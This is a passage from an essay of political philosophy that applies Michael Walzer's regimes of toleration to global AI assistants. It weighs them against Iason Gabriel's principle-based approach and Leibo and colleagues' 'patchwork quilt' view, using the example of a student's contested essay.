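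It is not obvious that a global assistant has any coexistence to arrange, because its users talk to it privately and may never meet through it, whereas the Greeks and Jews of Alexandria met in the market. But Walzer's regimes don't require much contact. He thinks consociation is probably easiest when the communities have little to do with one another, and that in empires people mixed comfortably only in neutral places such as markets and courts. The assistant's answers also affect people outside the conversation. If the student publishes her essay, people who hate its argument will read it, and a tutor's account of a neighbouring people affects how pupils treat them.

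Privacy weakens the comparison in one respect. A Jewish trader in Alexandria could see an official favour a Greek, and could protest. A student who asks an assistant for an essay sees only her own and can't tell whether the assistant wrote a better one for her opponent. Users therefore depend on researchers who send matched requests and compare the results, and developers have to give those researchers enough access to do it.

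The most persuasive objection is that an assistant is less like a regime than like somebody who works in one. Walzer describes civil servants as "domestic diplomats" who manage coexistence between groups that don't want close relations. They are polite as a formality, whether or not they like the people involved. An assistant that helps both an imam and an atheist has a similar job.

Walzer's categories are best applied to the whole arrangement: the law, the developer's rules, the operator's instructions and the user's options. The regime only partly determines the assistant's role, which has to be considered separately. An assistant acting as a teacher should help a student write an essay that makes the best case for her position, and do the same for a classmate who disagrees. An assistant at a tax office's help desk could reasonably decline to help with either essay. One advising a diplomat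 might explain how foreign readers would react to each position without recommending either.

The comparison with officials also has a weakness, because officials did not all apply rules the same way. In imperial and national bureaucracies, some ignored a harsh order, warned a family or took a bribe to look away. This was often unfair, but it made some bad rules bearable. A single model can carry out an instruction in every office at once, with much less variation. A government that replaced its clerks with an assistant could therefore end up with a stricter regime without changing any law.

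### Two rival approaches

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, begins with principles instead of institutions in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argues that the main task is to find fair principles for AI that people can endorse despite their different moral beliefs, which does not require anyone to identify the true morality. He discusses three ways to look for them:

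- People might already agree on some values for different reasons, an idea that Rawls called an overlapping consensus. Human rights are the obvious candidate.
- They might choose principles behind a "veil of ignorance," also Rawls's idea, without knowing what position in society they will hold.
- They might combine their actual views by voting or deliberating.

These methods could give the student different answers. Free expression is a human right, but some governments that have endorsed it also ban her essay. People behind the veil of ignorance would not know whether they were the student or her devout neighbour, so they would probably want an assistant that helps both and warns them of legal risks. A worldwide vote could easily go against her, since only about forty countries allow same-sex marriage. Somebody would still have to choose a method, which is nearly as contentious as the essay.

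Walzer's *Thick and Thin* (1994) gives another reason to doubt that a consensus would settle much. Walzer recalls watching marchers in Prague in 1989 who carried signs with words such as "Truth" and "Justice." Foreign viewers understood at once and sympathised, but they gave the words meanings from their own societies. Reiner explains that for Walzer this thin, shared morality is real but cannot be the foundation of a fuller universal code. The student's government and a human rights lawyer may both support "the family" and mean quite different things by it.

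But Gabriel's approach can be defended. Kozlarek cites the philosopher Axel Honneth, who objects that Walzer rejects procedural theories too quickly, because they explicitly aim to provide a fair framework in which a plural culture can develop. Walzer also accepts a universal minimum. He thinks peace and the restraints it requires are valuable everywhere and roughly match the usual account of basic human rights. That account normally includes free expression, so on a generous reading Walzer's minimum protects the student's essay. On a stricter reading, it protects her from the men outside her door but doesn't protect her right to publish. Gabriel and Walzer therefore disagree less about her safety than about how much lies above the minimum and who should decide that.

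Joel Leibo and colleagues (2025), who compare society to a patchwork quilt, are closer to Walzer. They treat lasting disagreement as normal and reject the assumption that rational people would agree on one ethics if they talked for long enough. They want assistants to follow the norms of each situation and adapt as those norms change, with communities able to customise them and authority spread over many centres. On this view, an assistant should behave differently depending on whether the student is writing for a debating class, a newspaper or a religious service. Walzer's regimes capture such differences poorly because they sort people mainly by group and state.

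Walzer adds a long record, including Bosnia and the millets, of what happens to institutions that give communities their own rules. That record makes a proposal for community norms seem less simple. His regimes also make it harder to say that "the community" decides without saying who speaks for it and whether a person like the student can leave.

The scheme is much less helpful for setting exact limits. In a 2001 Chinese review of *On Toleration*, Liu Qing observes that Walzer avoids a philosophical verdict on conflicts of value, so the limits of toleration depend largely on judgments made in context. A developer can learn from Walzer to ask who bears the burden of a refusal, but he gives no rule for deciding when a government's ban is bad enough to defy.

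Walzer's groups also have fairly clear members, whereas the student may be a lesbian, a devout believer and a patriot. Kozlarek argues that toleration presupposes identities with little inner conflict, and that this fits a globalised world badly. Walzer discusses people with divided identities in his final chapter, but he thinks they still depend on more settled groups for the cultures they combine or resist. Even if he is right, making the student choose between a religious assistant and a secular one would serve her poorly. She may want help with the essay and with a prayer on the same evening, and only some of the five regimes would let one assistant help with both.
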